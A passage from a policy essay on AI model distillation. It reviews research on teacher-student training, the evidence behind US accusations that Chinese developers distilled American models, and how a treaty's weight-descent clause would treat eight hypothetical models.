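How much a student gains depends as much on its base model as on its teacher, and the strongest teacher is often not the best one. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 and 235 billion weights often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. R1 did little for a student with three billion weights, and teachers from a distant model family tended to do worse than closer ones. The researchers found no simple rule based on size or family for pairing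 teachers with students. A treaty that restricted the outputs of only the strongest models would therefore miss some of the more useful teachers.

### Coding agents

Mathematics contests reward a single short answer, but an agent's work takes many steps and small errors can accumulate, so there was reason to expect distillation to help agents less. The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real issues from Python software projects. The agent has to find the relevant code and change it so that the project's tests pass.

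Early student models gained a lot from little training data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (July 2026) gathers several of these results. In the first it lists, training on fewer than 500 logs of successful sessions raised a 32-billion-weight model's score by 14 points. Two later projects reached 40% and 51%, when the best proprietary models were above 70%. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), a seven-billion-weight model fine-tuned on session logs scored 46.8%, and the best 32-billion-weight model in the comparison, from another group, scored 62.4%. R1 had scored 49.2% in January 2025, so within fifteen months a model with about a hundredth of its weights had come close to its score, though the comparison is loose because the software around the models differed.

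The base model makes a large difference here too. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned two base models on successful runs by Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, on tasks from a set of 2,400. The one built on Qwen2.5-72B solved 43.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and the one built on GLM-4.5-Air, from another Chinese developer, solved 35.2%.

The training equipment is modest. *SWE-Next* (2026) trained a student on 3,700 session logs written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, using eight A100 chips, a type Nvidia introduced in 2020.

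By November 2026, researchers could also transfer coding skill by having a teacher model score the student's own sessions. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored the steps that GLM-4.5-Air took, although the two models come from different families and split text into different tokens. The method improved students on three benchmarks, including one that covers programming languages other than Python. It still worked when the teacher scored only one batch of sessions recorded before training, which cut computing time by 59% to 73%. Training statistics can be misleading, however. In one configuration, GLM-4.5-Air began repeating itself severely while its loss kept falling.

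### Skills that stay where the training put them

Training a student to do better at one task often leaves related abilities unchanged. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared very small models, with 0.6 billion weights, on summarising and classifying text. The student of a reasoning model wrote the best summaries, scoring 75.1 against 71.0 for the student of another teacher. The second student was better at classification, scoring 66.3 against at most 57.8 for students of the two eight-billion-weight teachers. A developer who wants several abilities may need several teachers.

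The 2023 finding about style has a counterpart for reasoning. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that students reproduce the length of their teacher's reasoning traces without learning what the teacher uses that length for. A student's long, careful-looking working is therefore weak evidence that it reasoned carefully.

Part of the gain may not come from the teacher. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American open-weight models on financial reasoning problems with answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. As a control, they trained a model on its own outputs, and it reached the same score as the one trained on DeepSeek's answers. Their company, CTGT, sells financial models, and the study covers one narrow field, but the control is a good one and most of the experiments above lack it. Without it, a higher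 score could come more from practice with the format and the field than from anything particular to the teacher.

### Starting from random weights

Every student from ChatGPT's imitators onwards began as a finished or nearly finished model, whereas Cedar, in the treaty example, began from random weights. Fewer experiments start that way, probably because a developer who can download a strong base model has little reason to.

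Training a student on another model's outputs works on small tasks. Hinton's digit-recognition student began with random weights and came close to its teacher's accuracy. Huang and colleagues cite Phi-1, a small programming model Microsoft released in 2023, which learned partly from material GPT-3.5 had written and beat much larger models on two programming tests.

General models can be pretrained partly on a teacher's text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) trained new models with 1.5 billion weights on 200 million tokens of web text plus text generated by Llama 3.1 8B. They predicted text better than models trained on the web text alone, and larger students gained more. In a related test, where existing models trained further on rephrased documents, a stronger rephrasing model helped only up to a point, and some models gained from text rephrased by a model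 of their own size. Much of the benefit seems to come from training on the same material in different wordings.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) adds distillation to pretraining. Its students sometimes outperformed their teachers, and in one pairing the student scored higher on most tests. A student in pretraining presumably also learns from the underlying text, so its teacher doesn't set a firm upper limit on its capability.

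None of these results comes close to a student trained from scratch that matches a leading general model. If Alder's two million chemistry answers were as long as R1's examples, they would total about 11 billion tokens. Meta used more than 1,400 times as many to pretrain Llama 3.1. Buying that many output tokens at $10 per million would cost $156 million.

Cedar's developer therefore has two realistic options. The first is to pretrain Cedar on ordinary text and then fine-tune it on Alder's answers. This takes as much pretraining computation as any other model of Cedar's size, and distillation saves only the work of finding out how to get from the pretrained model to Alder's ability in chemistry. The second is to start from an open-weight model, which takes far less computation but brings Cedar under any weight-descent clause that lists that model.

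### Matching a teacher and passing it

On a sufficiently narrow task, a small student can match the best models available. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) describes a student trained to predict what crowds of readers pay attention to in a document. The teacher combined the judgments of five frontier models, and the student, the eight-billion-weight Qwen3-8B, learned from the combined scores on 10,000 documents. The student did as well as the best single frontier model, within the margin of error. It scored slightly below the combined teacher, keeping about 90% of the teacher's advantage over a simple baseline.

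In broader tests, students usually perform worse than their teachers. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) gives a reason, at least for small students and on-policy distillation. Before training, the researchers had each student attempt every problem many times and recorded which ones it solved at least once. Distillation made the student right more often on a single attempt, but its single-attempt score never reached the share of problems it had solved at least once before training. Problems it had never solved made up about a quarter to three fifths of the tests but accounted for at most an eighth of the improvement. In some cases, distillation put more problems out of the student's reach than it brought within reach.

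On this evidence, distillation mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, which would explain why the base model matters so much. Testers could therefore judge which open-weight models would make dangerous students by giving each model a hundred attempts at a hazardous task instead of one. A task the model completes three times in a hundred is a better candidate for distillation than one it never completes.

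Students sometimes outperform their teachers, and the extra ability usually has an identifiable source, such as size. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a system that called a small model between 3 and 85 times per question and combined the results. A student with 1.7 billion weights stayed well below the teacher under every training method the researchers tried. A student with 4 billion weights surpassed it, though the larger model may have been better to begin with.

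Selecting the teacher's best outputs may also add capability. If a teacher solves a problem in three attempts out of ten and the developer keeps only those three, the student trains on text that is better than the teacher's average. DeepSeek filtered R1's solutions this way. Further training can add more. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve its distilled students substantially, but left that work to others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the company's larger Opus model, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes much of this to distillation from Opus inside the company. Anthropic had full access to Opus, which a rival with an API account doesn't have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a developer catch up, and that overtaking the rival requires better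 algorithms or data of its own.

### What the student costs

DeepSeek reports that training R1 took about 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. That excludes pretraining the base model, which was far more expensive. Creating the examples used to train the six students took about 5,000 of the 147,000 hours, or $10,000.

DeepSeek doesn't give the cost of training the students, but the formula for training compute gives an estimate. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek went through them two or three times. For the 32-billion-weight student, that makes

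6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion × (2 to 3) ≈ 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible rate for an H800 chip, the run takes 1,500 to 2,300 chip-hours and costs $3,000 to $4,600. The examples and training together cost about a twentieth of what DeepSeek spent on R1 after pretraining. An outsider buying 4.3 billion tokens at $10 per million would pay $43,000, and more if they had to discard many wrong answers.

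The student took little computation to train because it started from a base model that someone else had already pretrained. If Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-32B on about as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1, that took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a thousand times the computation of the distillation run. A country or company without access to good open weights would have to do the pretraining itself.

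Reaching the frontier takes more computation still. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly starting material and attributes the large gains to reinforcement learning on problems that software can check. According to Interconnects, most of that computation goes to generating the model's own attempts, which text from another model can't replace. A teacher can grade the attempts, as in Hong and colleagues' marking schemes, but the student's developer still has to produce them.

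That requirement slows a developer who is short of chips, but the totals can still be small by regulatory standards. At the same assumed speed, all 147,000 chip-hours used for R1 come to about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one six-hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

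## The dispute over DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and OpenAI soon suspected that the model had learned partly from ChatGPT. American companies and government agencies have since accused at least six Chinese developers of training on American models' outputs without permission. The accusations are about text that the models returned to users, not about copying the weights of Claude or GPT. Even if every charge is true, the accused models would therefore fall outside a weight-descent clause that listed Claude and GPT.

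Politicians often describe both distilling a model and copying its weights as theft. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, treats them as separate dangers. Mahmood, who works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told a U.S. House committee that stolen weights would let a thief reproduce a model exactly, while distillation produces imitations. The testimony includes one theft that a jury has ruled on, which involved neither weights nor outputs. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than two thousand pages of the company's AI trade secrets.

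### R1 and DeepSeek's account of it

OpenAI first raised its concerns privately and began investigating with its partner Microsoft whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither Sacks nor OpenAI published that evidence. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China said it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1.

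The best-known clue was that V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. Mahmood takes this as a sign of how heavily DeepSeek distilled. But V3 could also have picked this up accidentally, because by 2024 the web held many of ChatGPT's answers, and any developer who trains on web pages trains on some of them. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding text from other models, and that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers by OpenAI's models. Either explanation would lead V3 to call itself ChatGPT, so the clue doesn't show which is right. Even by DeepSeek's account, V3 learned something from OpenAI's outputs, though by accident.

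DeepSeek answered the allegation about R1 during peer review at *Nature*, which published the R1 paper in September 2025. It told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news story, Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it. The article also reports that Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but thought other labs' attempts to repeat the method showed that DeepSeek probably didn't need OpenAI's examples.

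DeepSeek's training method is the better evidence. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from V3's base model and rewarded it for correct final answers, without showing it any worked examples. During this training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. The finished R1, which was also trained on examples of reasoning, scored 79.8%, so nearly all of its skill at contest mathematics could be reached without them.

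Mahmood thinks DeepSeek used a few accounts to collect a few thousand samples. These may be the small set of example conversations used in the next stage. DeepSeek says R1-Zero wrote the reasoning in those conversations, and that people and other models then edited it to read more naturally. Regardless of who wrote the conversations, they were not the source of R1's mathematical ability, since the intermediate version that DeepSeek trained on them scored 59.0% on the AIME, 19 points below R1-Zero.

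DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI. R1 also trained on conversation and writing data left over from V3. DeepSeek has not published that data, so some of it could have come from an American model. R1's reasoning, though, very probably came from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's figures

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent the Select Committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work while it trained a successor to R1. OpenAI based this on an internal review that linked accounts on its platform to DeepSeek employees. Defense One (2026) quotes OpenAI as having seen activity "indicative of ongoing attempts" to distil its models, which is not a claim that any released model contains the results. The memo also reported similar activity from other Chinese companies and university laboratories,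 and occasionally from Russia. Mahmood notes that some of this activity used OpenAI's models to filter training data and to stand in for human raters.

Eleven days later, Anthropic published the first detailed numbers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three companies.

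| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought | How Anthropic linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Work as an agent, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
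| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, use of tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions and said that other companies had seen the same actors in some cases. It published an approximation of one prompt but no logs, so outsiders cannot check the attributions or find out what happened to Claude's outputs. Its evidence on MiniMax is the strongest because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new version of Claude came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is suggestive but not proof, because engineers who used Claude for everyday programming would also switch quickly.

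DeepSeek's exchanges make up about 1% of the total. If each produced as much text as the average example DeepSeek used to train the six models it distilled from R1, they would amount to about 800 million tokens, less than a fifth of what those models trained on. That could still matter a good deal. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a model's AIME score by training it on 1,000 traces, and where Claude was grading answers, the useful output could have been just a short grade.

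In a letter dated June 10, which Reuters saw and Euronext carried, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic said this was the largest known attack of its kind on the company. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

All of these figures come from Anthropic. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, adds them up to at least 44.8 million exchanges and labels them as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for the chip export controls it already supported. Neither fact makes the counts wrong. Anthropic knows how many requests its servers received, but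 much less about what the senders did with the answers.

### The advisory of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation made the U.S. government's most detailed accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object that these companies broke the American developers' terms of use and that distillation is the "critical core" of how they build models.

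For each company, the agencies list the teacher models and the skills the company sought from them. For DeepSeek, they name twelve American models, which they say it distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list is inconsistent with that account, given the models' release dates.

| Teacher listed for DeepSeek | Released | Before R1 (January 2025)? | Before the updated R1 (late May 2025)? |
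|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this is GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Possibly | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, as GPT-4.1 nano | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | By six days |
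| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

At most three of the twelve models on the list existed when DeepSeek released R1. Those three answer without a long reasoning trace, and the list omits o1, the OpenAI model whose reasoning a rival would most have wanted in 2024. The nine skills listed for DeepSeek include legal work, writing and agent functions, but not mathematics or competitive programming, which R1 was known for. The list is therefore no evidence that the original R1's reasoning ability came from OpenAI's models.

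The public advisory could support a claim about later models. DeepSeek updated R1 in late May 2025 and kept releasing models under the V3 name until the end of that year. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) mentions that some developers suspected the updated R1 of learning from Gemini, which is possible given the dates. But three of the listed teachers came out in August or September, after the period the agencies give, so either the period or the list is wrong. The agencies may have merged records from several years and models under the two most famous names. They may also hold classified evidence that fits better, but readers of the advisory can't assess it.

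### Is distillation the "critical core"?

The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies valued American outputs, but not how much their models gained from them. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens from American models would be less than a thousandth of that. But a little well-chosen text late in training can change a model a great deal, so the small share doesn't show that distillation was unimportant.

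Training the same model with and without the teacher's outputs would show how much those outputs contributed. The closest published experiments give mixed evidence. R1-Zero learned contest mathematics without a teacher, but DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student of R1 far outscored the same base model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Distillation can thus provide most of a small model's gains when the teacher is much stronger, while a large developer can reach similar skill by itself if it has the chips for reinforcement learning. Neither experiment used an American teacher, and no outsider has run such a comparison for Kimi, MiniMax or Qwen.

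Mahmood admits that the effect of distillation is hard to estimate, but argues that independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce a lag as regular as the one since 2023, with Chinese models staying about seven months behind American ones. But a company that learned from published research and bought similar chips a little later might also follow at a steady distance. The American lead in capability was also less steady than the lag in time. SCSP estimates from a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, that the lead was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. It was narrowest when DeepSeek released R1, the model for which the evidence of training on American models' outputs is weakest. SCSP warns that benchmark data alone cannot separate Chinese engineering gains from those due to distillation.

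The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure does leave a lot out, but the price of outputs from American models is a small part of that. At $10 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $10,000 and a hundred billion would cost $1 million. Any larger saving would have come from research that DeepSeek didn't have to do, and the agencies don't estimate it.

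In spring 2026, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argued for sanctions on the Chinese laboratories but acknowledged that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any of them. The agencies' later advisory didn't establish this either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, a milder claim than the agencies'. The public evidence looks strongest for MiniMax, because Anthropic counted 13 million exchanges and noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It looks weakest for DeepSeek, the company the agencies describe first and at greatest length.

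China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the day after the advisory appeared. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in America. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The charge of double standards is partly fair, since Yu and colleagues at the American company CTGT trained models on DeepSeek's answers. But DeepSeek publishes R1's weights under a licence that expressly permits distillation, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their outputs. The ministry defended the technique but did not address permission.

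### What Chinese documents show

Reuters instead read what Chinese developers had written themselves. Its review, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), covers more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. One is the Shanghai Jiao Tong University project that fine-tuned a Qwen model on translated o1 answers. In an April 2025 document, Alibaba researchers describe using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it to train smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan describes using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should share a programming task, and training a smaller model on the plans.

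This is the firmest evidence in the dispute, because the developers published it under their own names and had no reason to invent it. It establishes that Chinese companies routinely train on American models' outputs. However, the projects Reuters describes mostly produced small or specialised models, so they don't establish that a company's leading model depended on American teacher models.

Reuters also found that Chinese officials have encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for the country's manufacturers, though the government documents contain no instruction to distil American models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of chips because they can use the answer to one expensive query in training repeatedly.

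People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap with American developers has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. R1 gives the second view some support, since DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning method and others have repeated it. But neither side gave Reuters a measurement, and the companies hold the records that could provide one.

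### Contracts, bills and talks

Distillation is not illegal in itself, so American developers rely first on their contracts. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without permission. If a customer breaches these terms, the company can close the account or sue. But the contract binds only the customer who accepted it, not someone who finds the outputs on a public web page, and suing a company in China is difficult. Export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune in June.

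Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. By the time of its February report, it had tightened identity checks for the account types fraudsters used most, including education, security research and start-up accounts, and had built software to detect suspicious patterns of requests. In October it also stopped customers from altering earlier parts of a conversation, to protect Claude's reasoning, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

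The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise companies to go further and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the text is less useful as training data. A customer whom the company wrongly suspects could then get worse answers without knowing it, which could be dangerous for a chemist using Alder in a hospital laboratory.

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a White House memo that accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models, without naming a company. Kratsios conceded that the resulting models don't match the originals' full capabilities, as Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports. The memo promised that the government would share information with American developers, help them coordinate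 and agree on good practice, and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. Coordination is difficult because competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law, and a Just Security article calls for government guidance that would let them share evidence of distillation.

A stronger bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, was already before Congress. Introduced on April 15, it would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would create a public list of them. Officials would then decide whether to put each one on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it, and the president could choose to freeze its assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22, but it had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*,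 was still urging Congress to pass it. In October, members of both parties proposed a milder bill that would have the government's standards institute write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Zhou found that by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation.

US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property, according to people who spoke to Reuters. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice. It said it was open to acting where distillation did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitment. That offer means little while the two governments disagree about whether training on a model's answers is theft.

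### Controlling the teacher instead of the student

If companies could keep their models' outputs away from unauthorised developers, a treaty might not need to cover students at all. The company that runs Alder sees every request and can refuse any. Nobody would have to examine Cedar, prove where its training data came from or agree on a test of its chemistry ability. Each government could require its own companies to verify customers and keep records, and could punish companies that didn't under its own law. Only a few companies run frontier models, so there would be few to inspect.

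The latest evidence suggests that such controls have some effect. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported in December 2026 that Chinese developers were rushing to Google's newest models because OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their defences. *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of that report, adds that Google was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. The original report relies on unnamed sources and Google had not commented publicly, so the details may change. If the report is right, Claude and GPT had probably become harder to use, since developers would otherwise have had little reason to move. They also lost little by moving, because how much a student model can learn depends on the best teacher model still available, and Gemini 4 is one of the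 best.

A treaty could address that problem by binding every frontier developer at once, but it would have to catch quite small projects. Anthropic recognised the campaigns against Claude by their volume and repetition, with near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times. A developer who wants one narrow skill may need far fewer requests in total. Muennighoff and colleagues collected only about 59,000 answers from Gemini, and a busy software company could send that many requests in an ordinary month. If an AI provider set its detection threshold low enough to notice a project of that size, it would also block many legitimate customers.

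Legitimate customers can also publish or sell the outputs they receive, and a company has no control over this even if it checks its customers perfectly. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct collection fairly easy to stop and the purchase of other people's conversations much harder to stop. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

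Developers can't cut off access to an open-weight model by closing accounts, because anyone who has downloaded it can generate as much text as their chips allow. The agencies' list of Moonshot's teachers includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under a licence that allows this use. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so restricting access to closed models could keep the newest abilities out of students for about that long. Once an open-weight model can do dangerous chemistry, restricting access to Alder does little to keep that ability out of students.

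Developers can train new student models for years on the text they have already collected, and no one can take it back. At a modest 1,000 tokens each, the 44.8 million exchanges that Anthropic reported would come to about 45 billion tokens, ten times what DeepSeek used to train R1's six students. This text matters less for commercial competition each month, since answers from an old Claude are of little help in matching a new one. It matters more for safety, because a correct answer about a dangerous chemical process stays correct, and a better base model trained on the same answers might learn more from them.

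Access control could reduce the number of unauthorised student models and delay the most capable ones, so it is worth having alongside a treaty's definition of covered models. It can't replace that definition, because developers in any country can distil their own models. Anthropic points out that leading developers routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper ones. If Alder's developer trained Cedar from random weights on Alder's answers, it would need nobody's permission. Cedar would have the dangerous chemistry knowledge but no weight descent from Alder, even if every access rule worked as intended.

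## What a weight-descent clause covers, case by case

Even a treaty that controls access to dangerous models has to define which models it covers, and the wording decides cases like Cedar. A weight-descent clause might read:

> 1. This agreement covers every model listed in the annex and every model that descends from a listed model.
> 2. Model B descends from model A if anyone made B's weights by copying any of A's weights, by any means, or by modifying them through further training, rounding, deletion, merging or any other operation.
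> 3. Descent continues through any number of steps, and neither later training nor a loss of ability ends it.
> 4. Training a model on text, probabilities or scores that another model produced does not by itself create descent.

Paragraph 2 is deliberately broad. A merge descends from Alder even if Alder counts for only one percent of it. A model also descends from Alder if it is built around a layer that someone recovered through Alder's API, as Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models.

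Paragraph 4 is useful, even though few people would call a student a copy, because the phrase "any model derived from a listed model" alone would invite a dispute. When a developer trains a student on its teacher's probabilities, the software runs the teacher's weights at every step, so a lawyer could fairly argue that the student's weights derive from them. Another lawyer would answer that nobody copied any weights. It is better to settle this while drafting than after someone has trained the model.

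### The eight cases

Suppose the annex lists only Alder, a model with a trillion weights that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and is available to customers only through an API.

Case A is Birch, the copy of Alder that a company fine-tuned on chemistry papers. The clause covers it because Birch's weights are Alder's weights plus small changes.

Case B is Cedar, which started from random weights and learned from Alder's answers. Paragraph 4 doesn't cover Cedar, and wouldn't even if all of its training text had come from Alder.

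In case C, a developer downloads an open-weight model with 32 billion weights and fine-tunes it on 10,000 of Alder's answers. The result descends from the open-weight model, but that model isn't in the annex, so the clause doesn't apply. This is probably the easiest of the eight for an outsider to make. If the answers average 5,000 tokens, they cost about $500 at $10 per million tokens. One training pass through them takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or nine hours on a single H800 chip.

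Case D is a model trained on web pages, some of which happened to contain Alder's answers. The clause doesn't cover it, and most drafters would want that. Almost any model trained on recent web pages has some answers from other models in its training data, as DeepSeek says was true of V3, so a clause that covered case D would cover a large share of new models.

Case E is a model whose outputs Alder only graded during training, as in the marking schemes of Hong and colleagues. Alder's grades shaped every update, but none of its text was used in training. The clause doesn't cover this model either.

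In Case F, Alder's own developer wants a smaller, cheaper model and trains it on Alder's answers. The clause covers the small model if the developer makes it by deleting half of Alder's weights and training what remains on the full Alder's answers, but not if the developer starts from random weights. The two small models might behave almost identically, so a company could avoid the treaty's testing duties by paying for fresh pretraining.

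Case G is a student of a student, a model trained on Cedar's answers. It has no weights from Alder or Cedar, so it is outside the clause. Copies of Cedar are outside too, because a copy of an unlisted model descends only from an unlisted model. If inspectors discovered Cedar and the parties added it to the annex, the clause would immediately cover every copy and fine-tuned version of Cedar, but still not the model in case G.

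In case H, a developer who never used Alder trains a model from scratch, and it is as good at chemistry as Alder. The clause doesn't cover this model, and no rule based on ancestry could cover it.

### Does the clause fail?

The argument against a weight-descent clause is that it leaves out some models with the abilities the treaty exists to control. A model can gain those abilities by training on another model's outputs, but the clause covers only models descended through weights.

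Paragraphs 2 and 4 make the premise about weights true by definition. The premise about ability is also hard to deny. Some treaty duties, such as guarding Alder's weights against theft, apply to one particular file, but the reason to guard that file is what the model can do.

The premise about outputs is only partly true, because student models usually fall short of their teacher models and gain more in some subjects than in others.

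Even without distillation, a weight-descent clause would miss dangerous models, as case H shows. Distillation makes escaping the clause cheaper. The developer in case H must spend roughly what Alder's developer spent, while the developer in case C spends about $500 on answers and perhaps $20 on chips. Case C's model will be worse than Alder, and how much worse depends heavily on its base model.

The claim that the clause fails, rather than just misses some models, also depends on the premise that someone who can't get a copy of Alder can get a student model that serves the same purpose. The main objections all concern this premise.

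A student may lose too much of its teacher's ability to be dangerous, depending on how far the teacher is above the danger line. Suppose testers score chemistry ability from 0 to 100, the parties regard anything above 60 as dangerous, and a typical student keeps nine tenths of its teacher's score. If Alder scores 65, its student scores 58.5, which is below the line. If Alder scores 90, its student scores 81, which is still well above it. So partial transfer protects a treaty only while the best available teachers are barely dangerous, and the protection shrinks with each generation as teachers improve.

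A better objection is that the parties could list the base models, since most students begin as someone else's open-weight model. If the annex included the open-weight model in case C, the clause would cover the student by descent from its base, and nobody would have to prove that the student had learned anything from Alder. The list might be short, because few organisations can afford to pretrain a good base model.

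But the bases are mostly harmless on their own, and listing one would also cover every hospital note-taking assistant built on it. The parties could limit the duties to versions fine-tuned on hazardous subjects, but then a model's duties would depend on its training data, and descent would only narrow the search. Copies already downloaded would also be hard to find. Listing bases might still be worthwhile for the few strongest open-weight models. It would not cover cases B, D, G and H, where the model started from random weights.

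The clause also usefully covers copies, and the objection is right on this point. American export officials explained why in 2025. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights could gain permanent access to everything the model can do. Anyone can store, copy and send the weights with ordinary computers, so one leak is hard to contain. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with chemical or biological weapons.

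A distiller is worse off on each count. They have to send many requests to a company that can refuse them, wait for training to finish, and accept a weaker model. Alder's safeguards may also block the most dangerous questions, although the distilled model can still pick up general skill in chemistry from answers to harmless ones.

So a state that dropped the clause because it misses Cedar would lose coverage of Birch, which is the more capable model in most realistic versions of the story. Still, drafters can't rely on the clause alone. Officials and researchers have already written texts that combine descent with other tests or replace it altogether.

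### The export rule of January 2025

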